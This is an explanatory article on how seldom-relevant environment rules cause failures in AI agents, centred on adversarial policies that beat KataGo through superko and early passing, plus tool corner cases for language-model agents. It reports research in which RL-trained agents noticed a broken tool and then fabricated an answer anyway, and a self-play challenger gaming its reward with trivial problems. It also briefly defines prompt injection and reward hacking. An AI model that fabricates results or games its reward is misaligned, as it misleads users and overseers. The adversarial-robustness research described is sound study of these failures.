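# Rarely exercised environment rules and the failures they cause in AI agents

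## Agents, environments and the rules that seldom matter

KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than any human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained an opponent that beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones and then be unable to take one back because of a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. That rule almost never affects who wins in ordinary play.

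All AI agents work under fixed rules, whether they are game programs, trading algorithms or language models with access to a company's database. Most of these rules shape nearly everything an agent does. A few hardly ever change the result, so an agent can perform very well without learning to handle them. An opponent who creates a situation where one of these rules matters can then make a strong agent fail badly. Most of the terms for describing such failures come from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward.

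### The basic terms

An *agent* observes something and chooses an action, and the *environment* is everything that determines the action's result. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) represents the environment as a transition model, $p(x' \mid x, u)$, the probability of arriving in state $x'$ after taking action $u$ in state $x$. In this model, a rule is part of that function. The rule that a chess pawn becomes another piece on reaching the far rank is one of many, and nothing in the function marks it as more or less important than the others.

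The *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment, such as a position on a chessboard or the contents of a database. What belongs to the state depends on the rules, and it is easy to leave something out. Under *positional superko*, the Go repetition rule in the KataGo case, a player may not place a stone that recreates any position from earlier in the game (passing is always legal). The full state therefore includes every earlier position as well as the stones now on the board. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) explains that two identical boards with different histories can have different values, because a capture may be legal on one and illegal on the other.

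Agents often observe only part of the environment's state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a robot in a maze. An office assistant that sees only the rows returned by a database query is in a similar position.

A *policy* is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. A thermostat has a policy one line long: below 19 degrees, switch on the heating. KataGo's policy comes from a neural network, which the program trained by *self-play*, that is, by learning from games against copies of itself. Murphy describes how this works in chess. One policy chooses White's move, the software swaps the two sides in its description of the board, and the same policy chooses Black's reply. From the point of view of either side the opponent has become part of the environment:

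$$p^{\pi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid \psi(s))\, p(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ is the opponent's, and $\psi$ swaps the sides. The formula implies that the agent's environment changes if a different opponent replaces the copy, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

*Search* means looking ahead before acting. KataGo's network suggests moves, and the program then explores continuations from the current position. Each position it examines is a *visit*, and more visits usually mean stronger play. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move, and KataGo was using 512 when it lost 91% of its games.

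A language-model agent acts mainly through *tool calls*. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request, for instance to look up an order, and other software carries it out. The result goes back into the conversation, and the model either makes another request or answers. The model receives the tool's description and results but never its code, so it can't see many of the environment's rules until they take effect. A tool may have *corner cases*, which are valid but unusual inputs or states in which it behaves differently from usual. For example, a customer search might return at most 100 records and drop the rest without notice. This causes a *silent failure*, a result that looks successful but is wrong, empty or incomplete. Practice with a tool helps. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a few common tools, and reports that its model Claude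 calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because its training included thousands of successful runs with them.

### Three kinds of rarity

A rule is *rarely exercised* if it seldom changes the outcome in the situations an agent meets in training. More precisely, replacing the rule with the simplest alternative in one game or task from training would have only a small probability of changing the outcome.

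Kharma and Schintke carried out something close to this replacement test on small Go boards. They computed the result of perfect play under superko for 23 boards. Twelve of these already had a value under a simpler repetition rule, and eleven of those values stayed the same. On the remaining board, of four lines by seven, Black still won, but by 12 points instead of all 28. The result fits the rule's reputation for seldom mattering, although small boards differ from the full game and programs don't meet perfect play in training.

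The probability that a rule decides the outcome is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{decides}) = P(\text{comes into play}) \times P(\text{decides} \mid \text{comes into play})$$

Either factor can make it small.

Some rules seldom apply. When traffic lights fail, drivers in many places must treat the junction as an all-way stop, but most go years without having to. Go has an unusually good count for one such rule. Japanese rules void a game that falls into endless repetition, whereas rule sets with superko ban the repeating move. *Quadruple Ko*, an online collection of such games, quotes the Nihon Ki-in, a Japanese Go association, which had recorded 24 voided games in its official tournaments by April 2015, or one in 8,261. Even strong human players can misplay these positions. By the collection's analysis, Lee Changho, a multiple world champion, let a 2005 game against Chang Hao end void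 when he could have connected his stones and won easily.

Other rules apply constantly but rarely matter. In countries without small coins, shops round a cash bill to the nearest five cents. This changes most cash payments by a cent or two but almost never affects what anyone can afford to buy, so a shopper could misunderstand the rule for years without consequence.

A state can also be rare when every rule that applies in it is ordinary. Suppose a driver on a single-track lane meets a lorry, with a cyclist close behind and the last passing place round a bend. The driver knows all the relevant rules (give way, reverse with care, leave room for cyclists) but has never had to apply them together. Each rule decides outcomes daily, so the product above does not identify this case, where only the probability of reaching the state is small. Testers can list the rules of a game or a tool and check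 them one at a time, but there are far too many combinations of familiar rules to list.

In all of these cases, how rare a rule or state is depends on the distribution of situations the agent faces. An opponent who wants the rule to matter can change that distribution.

### What the adversary may do

The agent under attack is the *victim*, and the player or program trained or chosen to make it fail is the *adversary*. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out assumptions that later work on Go has largely kept. The adversary is an ordinary participant that takes only actions the environment allows, and it cannot alter the victim or edit the victim's inputs. For example, a pedestrian can step into the road but cannot add noise to a car's camera image, and a trader can place orders but cannot rewrite the record of someone else's. An adversary facing a customer-service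 agent would likewise be limited to requests that any customer might make.

The victim, for its part, follows a fixed policy. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. It also makes the attacker's task much simpler. With a frozen victim policy $\pi_v$, the game for two players becomes a problem for one:

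$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

The left side is the environment the adversary faces, which includes the victim's responses $a_v$. The attacker can now use the same training methods as for ordinary agents.

Studies differ in how much they let the adversary learn about the victim beforehand. Gleave and colleagues let the adversary play against the victim without limit but not see its internals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) also let the adversary run KataGo's network on any position, without seeing the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this "gray-box" access. The attack also worked against other Go programs that the adversary had never encountered, and human experts learned the strategy well enough to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.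 This suggests that being able to query a copy of a program makes a weakness easier to find but may not be necessary for exploiting it afterwards.

### Perturbation, prompt injection and reward hacking

These three problems resemble the failures described so far, and the literature sometimes runs them together.

Perturbation attacks falsify what the agent observes, whereas under the threat model above, everything the victim observes is real. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an early study on Atari video games, showed that altering the input image could make a trained policy miss the ball and lose the point, although the policy chose a good action on the original image. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar attack on Go from 2022, in which Lan and colleagues inserted two extra moves into positions. This made KataGo play poorly at fewer than 50 visits, even though the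 moves barely changed its estimated chances of winning under deeper search. Wang and colleagues object that no real opponent can do this, and that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

Failures caused by neglected rules are not always easy to distinguish from perturbation attacks. In one of the simulated robot contests that Gleave and colleagues studied, a runner had to get past a blocker, and the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time by dropping to the ground in a contorted pose and never standing up. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker had won by affecting what the runner observed, much as in a perturbation attack, though the observations were accurate. Legal actions can therefore exploit a fragile network even when no neglected rule is involved.

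An agent can fail over a rare rule even when the request is honest and the tool works as designed. It may, for example, mistake the first 100 records for the complete list. Such a failure doesn't require *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that a language-model agent reads during its work, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user.

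In *reward hacking*, the agent benefits by earning reward in a way the designer didn't want, because the reward fails to capture the designer's goal. Murphy imagines a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for contact with the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly without trying to win the match. KataGo, by contrast, was rewarded for winning, which is what its developer wanted, but it lost. The same oddity in an environment could help either the agent or its opponent, depending on which finds it first.

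### Average case and worst case

*Average-case* performance is the expected result over a stated distribution of situations. *Worst-case* performance is the result in the worst situation that the rules allow. Two other measures help connect them. The *failure rate* is the probability that the agent fails in a situation drawn from the stated distribution, and *regret* is how much worse the agent does in a situation than the best available policy would. An agent can fail with zero regret, for example by losing from a position that no available policy could have won.

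A high win rate is weak evidence of how a program performs in the worst case. Suppose a program always loses when a certain kind of position arises, which happens about once in 10,000 games against ordinary opponents, and wins 99.9% of all other games. The weakness lowers its overall win rate from 99.90% to 99.89%, a difference few tests would detect. An adversary that can steer nine games in ten into that position will win just over 90% of all its games against the same program.

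Game theory's exact measure of an agent's worst case is its *exploitability*, the amount the best possible opponent gains against it beyond what perfect play on both sides would yield. In a two-player contest like Go, exploitability is zero at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Murphy notes that self-play provably converges to such an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but the proofs concern idealised versions of self-play. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, so nobody can compute a program's exploitability there, and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound. For KataGo, that bound was already high in 2023, because the adversary trained by Wang and colleagues won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

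Because perfection is too much to expect, Tseng and colleagues propose a weaker standard. A system is *human-robust* if there is no moment at which an all-knowing observer could hand the decision to a competent human and consistently get a substantially better outcome. KataGo fails this test in the game with the two stones, because an amateur would have kept them.

Engineering research on language-model agents has run into the same problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise judges even leading agents unreliable enough to pose risks and limit their use in many settings. One of the measures Rabanser and colleagues use is a consistency score, which shows differences that a mean success rate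 hides. They run each task several times, take the share of successes $p$, and average $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, while an agent that succeeds four times in five on every task scores 0.36, although both have a mean success rate of 80%. A user who can learn which tasks to avoid will prefer the consistent agent. An adversary who can choose the task will also prefer it, because there are tasks on which it always fails.

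Rabanser and colleagues test agents under natural variation and accidental faults rather than adversarial attacks. One of their methods is *fault injection*, deliberately making a tool malfunction to see how the agent responds. They exclude severe harm from their overall score because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the mean, the worst result over all tested runs, and the average of the worst fifth. This is more informative than a mean alone, but the worst tested run is still an optimistic estimate of the true worst case, which a more thorough search might reveal.

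### Non-transitivity

The adversary trained by Wang and colleagues beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. This relation is *non-transitive*, as in rock, paper, scissors. A generally stronger player would beat the amateurs too, so the cycle suggests that the adversary wins by exploiting something particular to KataGo. Wang and colleagues consider non-transitivity when deciding whether a result counts as an attack. They also consider compute, since anyone with enough hardware could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer. Their adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The result is evidence against the argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as the players improve.

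The 2019 robots formed a longer cycle. The contorted blocker beat the runner, and the runner beat a normal blocker slightly more than half the time. The normal blocker won 78% of contests against a runner that could not see its opponent, and that blindfolded runner beat the contorted blocker almost every time.

A cycle shows that an agent has a specific weakness, but not what that weakness is. To identify it, researchers have to change one thing and play again, as Gleave and colleagues did when they hid the blocker. They also found that unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. In the KataGo case, Tseng and colleagues remark that giving away the two stones would have gained KataGo nothing even without superko, so neglect of that rule cannot be the whole explanation.

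## Why training gives little practice with rare rules

### The arithmetic

Suppose a rule decides the outcome in a fraction $p$ of an agent's training games. Over $N$ games, the agent plays about $Np$ such games, and it can learn how much the rule matters only from those. The chance that it plays none is about $e^{-Np}$, so if $Np$ is well below one, the agent will probably finish training without a single example.

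The rule also has little influence on the quantity that training minimises, which is the average error over all the data:

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{usual}} + p\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

Even a perfect grasp of the rule lowers $L$ by at most $p\,L_{\text{rare}}$.

Volunteers' computers have been playing practice games for KataGo's public training run since November 2020. By November 2026 they had played 106,306,899 games, according to the project's website. The site doesn't record which rules decided which games, but suppose, purely for illustration, that some rule decides one game in a million. The run would then contain about 106 games decided by that rule. At the latest weekly rate of 407,608 games, another would arrive roughly every two and a half weeks. Programs of this kind usually learn from a window of recent games, so the network would never train on all 106 at once. The same network also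 learns many board sizes and rule sets, which leaves fewer games for any one of them.

The effect on the average error would be tiny. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose self-play method KataGo builds on, predicts a result $v$ for each position and compares it with the actual result $z$, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The squared error $(z-v)^2$ is at most 4. A network that was completely wrong about every position in the 106 games would add only 0.000004 to its average. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) reports an average of 0.293 for a small AlphaZero-style program on a 9×9 Go board, about 73,000 times as much.

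These figures hold only while the opponents stay the same. An adversary who can force the situation raises $p$ to nearly 1. An agent that mishandles the rule then loses almost every game, even though there was almost no sign of the problem in training.

KataGo's history suggests that 106 examples may not be enough, though a person might pick up a rule of Go from two or three. From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair a weakness involving circular groups of stones by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions that contained them. That share is 800 times the one in the illustration, but Tseng and colleagues could still train adversaries that won with such groups.

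### Both players avoid the same situations

In self-play, the policy that is learning also determines which situations it learns from. AlphaZero's search chooses the next move to examine by a formula:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right]$$

$Q$ is the average value found for the move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it beforehand, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. A move with low $Q$ and low $P$ gets few visits. Each move's share of visits then becomes its training target for $P$, so a rarely visited move will start with a lower probability next time.

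AlphaZero adds random noise to $P$ at each move to counteract this. The noise can make the program try one odd move, but some situations require a series of them. Suppose one side has to make five particular moves and the policy plays each of them 1% of the time. Self-play will produce the series about once in ten billion attempts, because $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$. An adversary plays the five moves deliberately, while the victim replies as it normally would.

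Even when self-play reaches an unfamiliar position, the result may reinforce the network's error. If the network rates a lost position as safe, the opponent, who uses the same network, may miss the winning reply. If the player in the lost position then wins, the result seems to confirm the rating. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, counted such cases in Connect Four, which is small enough for a computer to play perfectly. Their AlphaZero-style agent reached 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, and that player went on to win from 117 of them (14%).

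Tseng and colleagues found that a Go program built on a different kind of neural network shares KataGo's trouble with circular groups. They therefore ruled out the type of network as the cause and proposed self-play as a likely candidate. They suggest that playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program in a local equilibrium.

### Games start from the same position

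AlphaZero begins every practice game from the opening position. For the first few moves, it chooses at random, in proportion to how often its search visited each move. After that, it always plays the most-visited move. In Trudeau and Bowling's experiments, the random phase lasted ten moves in Connect Four and two in 9×9 Go. Many games end before reaching the deeper positions, and those that reach them vary little by then. Each game also provides only one result to learn from, no matter how many positions it contains.

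Trudeau and Bowling's alternative, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions and begins many practice games from one of them. Two of the four versions they tried stored positions from earlier games, and the other two stored positions the program had only considered during search. All four visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game. In Connect Four, the number of distinct positions AlphaZero visited began to fall abruptly at the tenth move, where its random choices stopped.

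The researchers then had the trained programs play 500 games from the opening and compared each predicted result with the actual one. In 9×9 Go, AlphaZero's average squared error was 0.293, against 0.214 to 0.241 for the four versions of Go-Exploit. On positions that came up only in search, AlphaZero's error was 0.244, against 0.165 to 0.179 for Go-Exploit. The pattern was the same in Connect Four. AlphaZero had trained only on games from the opening, yet its predictions were less accurate than Go-Exploit's even on those games.

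This difference was smaller in win rates. At the end of training in 9×9 Go, all the programs did about equally well against a fixed reference opponent, although Go-Exploit still won 64% to 67% of its games against AlphaZero.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing more varied positions, because Go-Exploit also played shorter games. It finished about twice as many per training step, which gave it twice as many results to learn from. Its archive is also of limited help with rare rules. It contains only positions that the program has played or searched, and positions that come up often have more copies in the archive, so they are more likely to be selected. KataGo has long varied its openings and sometimes branches off from a game to try another move. When Trudeau and Bowling added those techniques to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it learned only slightly faster.

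### Approximate procedures that nearly always work

A network can fit almost all of its training data with a procedure that is simpler than the correct one. AlphaZero's training even favours this slightly, because it adds a penalty $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for large network weights $\theta$. If the exact procedure needs larger weights, it gives a lower total only when

$$p\,\Delta > c\left(\lVert\theta_{\text{exact}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_{\text{approx}}\rVert^2\right)$$

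where $\Delta$ is the error it saves in a game where the two procedures differ. With $p$ at one in a million, almost any extra cost tips the balance the other way. Without the penalty the exact procedure would still be better on paper, but the pressure to learn it would be proportional to $p$. KataGo's developer has suggested that something like this lies behind the trouble with circular groups, with the network having learned a local test of whether stones are safe that breaks down on large ones.

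Go is too big for anyone to check a program's moves against perfect play. Kong and colleagues could do so in their July 2026 study because they used two much smaller games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square from a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. A solver gives every position $s$ a *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number (starting from 0) that none of the positions reachable in one move has:

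$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{\,g(s') : s' \text{ reachable from } s\,\}$$

The player to move is losing exactly when $g(s)=0$, so a perfect move from a winning position is one that leaves the opponent in a state with $g=0$.

On a square board, the first player can easily win by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copying in one whatever the opponent does in the other. The plain AlphaZero-style agent followed this strategy exactly in the games that Kong and colleagues print for the 9×9 and 10×10 boards. The strategy fails on a 9×10 or 10×11 board because the row and column would differ in length, and perfect strategies for these boards are hard to describe. The agent's first move was wrong in every game on these boards.

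Kong and colleagues also trained a second agent with help from the solvers. Its self-play, search and predictions of results worked as before, but its training had one more term:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{moves}} + L_{\text{results}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{solver}}, \qquad L_{\text{solver}} = -\sum_m q_m \log p_m$$

Here $p_m$ is the network's probability for move $m$, and the target $q_m$ is close to zero except for the moves the solver rates best. For each setting, the researchers scored 60 complete games from three training runs and a few dozen positions reached by playing random legal moves.

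| Game | Agent | Games with no mistake | Agreement with solver in own games | Agreement on sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 (59%) |
| Connect Four | With solver labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Chomp 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 (50%) |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Chomp 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 (40%) |
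| Chomp 10×11 | With solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 (83%) |

The solver labels helped in every setting, which suggests that the network could play much better than the results of self-play had taught it to. In Connect Four, they also delayed the average first mistake from about the second move to about the sixth. Giving the network the last three board positions instead of one, a remedy proposed in earlier work on similar games, did not help in Chomp.

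This is only indirect evidence about rare situations. The plain agent usually made its first mistake at or near the opening, which comes up in every practice game, so rarity can't explain those mistakes. The training runs were also very short, with 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp agent and 14,000 for each Connect Four agent, and longer runs might have fixed many of the errors.

The sampled positions are more direct evidence. In Connect Four, the plain agent agreed with the solver much less often on these positions than in its own games, although with 56 positions the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The 10×11 Chomp agent with solver labels played 60 perfect games but got 6 of 35 sampled positions wrong. Kong and colleagues think that perfect play may have made it brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. However, their 9×10 agent made some mistakes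 in its games and none on the sampled positions.

### Mechanics that designers leave out

Sometimes $p$ is zero because the designers chose to leave out an awkward mechanic, which makes training cheaper and more stable. For example, OpenAI limited its program for the video game Dota 2 to a list of permitted items.

Developers of language-model agents do something similar when they build practice tools. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 1,000 code repositories of real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A language model rewrote the tools as simple Python functions and wrote tests for them. If a function failed its tests, the model could simplify the internal logic as long as it kept the input and output formats. The pipeline discarded functions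 that still failed after the maximum number of attempts.

Simplifying tools is a sensible way to get thousands of them working, but the logic that is hardest to reproduce probably includes many of the corner cases. An agent never sees a tool's code, so it can't tell the simplified version from the original.

Other pipelines use similar filters. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes automatically repairing synthetic tools and removing any component that remains broken or inconsistent after several attempts. *daVinci-Env* (2026) presents 45,320 software-engineering environments, filtered to remove tasks that were unsolvable or trivially easy. This filtering is reasonable because a broken tool or an impossible task can cause training to penalize an agent for doing the right thing, but agents encounter both in deployment.

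A difficult case that survives the filter may still teach nothing. A common method for training language-model agents, group relative policy optimisation, has the agent attempt each task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. If every attempt fails, every $r_i$ equals $\mu$ and the task gives no signal. An agent that handles some corner case correctly 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts ($1-0.99^8$). So the worse an agent is with a rule, the less it learns from meeting it.

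### Practice tools that mostly work

Language-model agents now get much of their practice in environments written by other language models. *Agent World Model* (2026) introduced 1,000 such environments, each with its own code and database. *AgentOmnia* lists 255,375 tools, about 51 per environment, which implies roughly 5,000 environments.

The tools in a training environment have to pass tests before an agent can use them. In *CrossEnv* (2026), the tests include invalid inputs and conflicting operations, so an agent will see some error messages. But passing the tests shows only that a tool behaves as its designers expected. A real tool can also time out, cut off a long result or follow a rule that its documentation leaves out.

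Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, criticize this kind of environment for assuming clear, helpful users and stable tools. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) makes the same criticism in nearly the same words. The two papers are not independent, since the Chinese company Meituan developed LongCat and employs several of Chen's co-authors.

Shi and colleagues examined three widely used training datasets. Tools that only read information made up more than 75% of the tools in each, and more than 90% in some. In over 90% of the practice tasks, the longest chain of dependent tool calls had a length of two or less. The researchers say this is because real services that change data tend to require accounts and complicated set-up, and because language models asked to invent tools mostly come up with common, simple ones. A language model did the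 classifying, but it agreed with at least one of two human experts on 97% or more of a 200-item sample.

An agent that practices this way rarely has to deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake. If it looks up the wrong record, it can look again, whereas a wrong deletion changes the data for every later step.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on 6,050 simple map and arithmetic tasks in which the tools always worked correctly. One version learned by imitating successful examples and another by reinforcement learning. Both did very well under the training conditions but worse when a tool returned an empty result with no warning, and the drop in performance grew as training went on.

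The researchers also broke a tool that the task needed and provided no substitute, so the right response was to say that the task couldn't be done. The original model did this 12.2% of the time. The rate fell to 0.3% after 200 steps of imitation training and stayed at or below 0.2% in later checkpoints. The reinforcement-learning version often noted that the tool had failed and then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues blame rewards designed on the assumption that every task had a solution. For the imitation-trained version, lack of practice does seem to be the main cause, because adding examples of refusal to its training data raised the rate to about 99%. The experiment used one small model and easy tasks, so its numbers don't apply to the leading commercial agents.

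Faults also make training slower, which helps explain why developers leave them out. In an experiment from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a small model learned more slowly and less steadily when 10% of its tool calls failed at random. Those failures came with a plain error message, and silent failures would presumably be harder to learn from.

Training is changing to include more errors and failures. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) gave its tools realistic errors for invalid inputs and missing resources. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), describes CLI-Gym, a project in which agents deliberately break software environments to create practice in repairing them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) treats the gap between training and deployment as a version of an old robotics problem, in which a robot trained in simulation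 has to cope with the real world.

*Agent-Reflex* (October 2026) comes closest to dealing with the arithmetic above. It recorded real tool failures, sorted them into eight families and inserted them into training in balanced numbers, so that the rare families came up often enough to learn from. This raises $p$ directly, but only for the kinds of failure that were recorded.

### Does self-play converge to perfect play?

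There is a theoretical argument that self-play should eventually correct all of these errors in a game like Go. Under superko every game must end, as long as passing ends it in the usual way, and the rules settle the value of every final position. The value of any other position to the player who is about to move is

$$v(s) = \max_a \left[-v(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because one side's gain is the other's loss. Now suppose that an agent stores a separate value for every position and keeps trying every legal move in each of them. It will first get the positions one move from the end right, then those two moves from the end, and so on back to the opening. The resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, and the rarity of a rule makes no difference.

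The argument applies only to two-player games with strictly opposed interests, such as Go. It also requires that every position and move keep coming up, that values be stored so that correcting one doesn't change the others, and that training time be unlimited. KataGo's training meets none of the last three conditions. Self-play keeps returning to the positions that the current policy makes likely. A neural network uses the same weights for all positions, so a correction in one place can cause an error in another. The run's roughly hundred million games can have reached only a tiny fraction of the possible states of Go.

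To be unexploitable, an agent only has to play correctly in the positions that some opponent could force on it, not in every position. Self-play covers a much smaller set, the positions that the agent reaches when playing itself. Training can therefore stabilize with neither copy finding an improvement, even though a different opponent would immediately find a way to beat the agent. The adversaries that beat KataGo show that it had not reached an equilibrium, so they do not contradict the theorem.

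In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) expect self-play in Go and chess to explore the rules well enough for superhuman play "given enough compute and model capacity". KataGo supports this because it is superhuman on average, but it can still be exploited. More compute alone would be a slow way to fix the remaining weaknesses. If a rule decides one game in a billion, 100 examples take 100 billion games, or about 4,700 years at KataGo's recent rate.

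It is more promising to raise $p$ by choosing practice situations differently. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that picks combinations of environment and opponent in which the agent's estimated regret is high, no matter how rarely they would otherwise arise.

For language-model agents, self-play often takes a form that the equilibrium argument doesn't cover. In Wei and colleagues' system, one model plays two roles. As challenger it inserts bugs into real software, and as solver it repairs them. This worked well, adding 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two standard tests of software repair. But the two roles aren't opponents in a zero-sum game, because the challenger's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

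$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed. (A bug that fails the system's validity checks earns −1.) A bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it never fixes costs 0.8. The penalty discourages impossible tasks, but it also discourages the challenger from returning to anything that the solver gets wrong every time.

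Wei and colleagues show that a capable challenger could also earn its full reward by setting a single narrow kind of problem, such as longer and longer multiplications, and the solver would then stop learning anything useful. In their experiments, a challenger without detailed guidance tended to produce trivial one-line bugs. They recommend basing challenges on a wide range of real code and stopping self-play before the challenger discovers its best strategy. For Go, by contrast, the convergence argument implies that there should be as much self-play as possible.

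## Two rules of Go that defeated a superhuman program

KataGo has lost well over a thousand test games because of two simple rules of Go. One ends the game when both players pass, and the other forbids any move that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's network receives both rules as input, but their details rarely change who wins against ordinary opponents.

### The rules of Go in brief

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The opponent captures a group and takes it off the board by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

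A player's *territory* is the empty area their stones surround. Under *area scoring*, the player with more stones and territory combined wins. (White also gets a few points for moving second, which the example below leaves out.) A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

Sometimes the two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, a situation called *ko*. Under the basic ko rule, a player who has just lost such a stone must play elsewhere or pass before recapturing.

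### One small board, counted twice

Human players rarely capture every doomed stone. They pass once they can both see how the fighting would end, agree on which stones are "dead" and remove them before counting. A computer needs rules it can apply without discussion. *The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, defines the whole game in ten such rules. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, players score their own stones plus every empty point that connects, directly or through other empty points, only to stones of their colour. An optional amendment lets players agree to remove dead stones. Without it, every stone on the board after the second pass counts as alive.

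The difference can reverse a result. In this invented position on a five-by-five board, B is a black stone, W is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
5   .  B  W  .  .
4   .  B  W  .  B
3   .  B  W  .  .
2   .  B  W  W  W
1   .  B  W  .  .
    a  b  c  d  e
```

Black holds the left side and White holds the right, apart from one black stone at e4. That stone is doomed because Black has no room to make two eyes there and White can surround it in three moves. Two human players would pass, remove the stone and count the right side for White.

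| | Human convention | Tromp-Taylor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Black's stones | 5 | 6 |
| Black's territory | 5 | 5 |
| Black's score | 10 | 11 |
| White's stones | 7 | 7 |
| White's territory | 8 | 2 |
| White's score | 15 | 9 |
| Points that count for nobody | 0 | 5 |

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, Black's stone at e4 scores one point. The five empty points around it now connect to both colours, so they count for neither player. White therefore loses by two points instead of winning by five.

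White can easily prevent this by capturing the stone before passing, so the rule hurts only a player who passes too early. Capturing the stone doesn't lower White's score under area scoring, because each stone White adds fills an empty point that would have counted for White anyway.

### The pass attack

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to make this mistake on a full-sized board. In a typical game described on the project's web page on the *Pass attack*, the adversary claims one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, but the stray stones prevent KataGo from scoring its own much larger territory.

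The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo's network playing without search. The researchers estimate that the network alone is about as strong as one of the hundred best players in Europe. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary trained on about 92,000 games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

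The adversary was still weak at Go. A novice on the team beat it overwhelmingly, both as Black and as White.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the adversary's games more closely. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. In every game, the network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86. The prediction would make sense if the stray stones were going to be removed before scoring.

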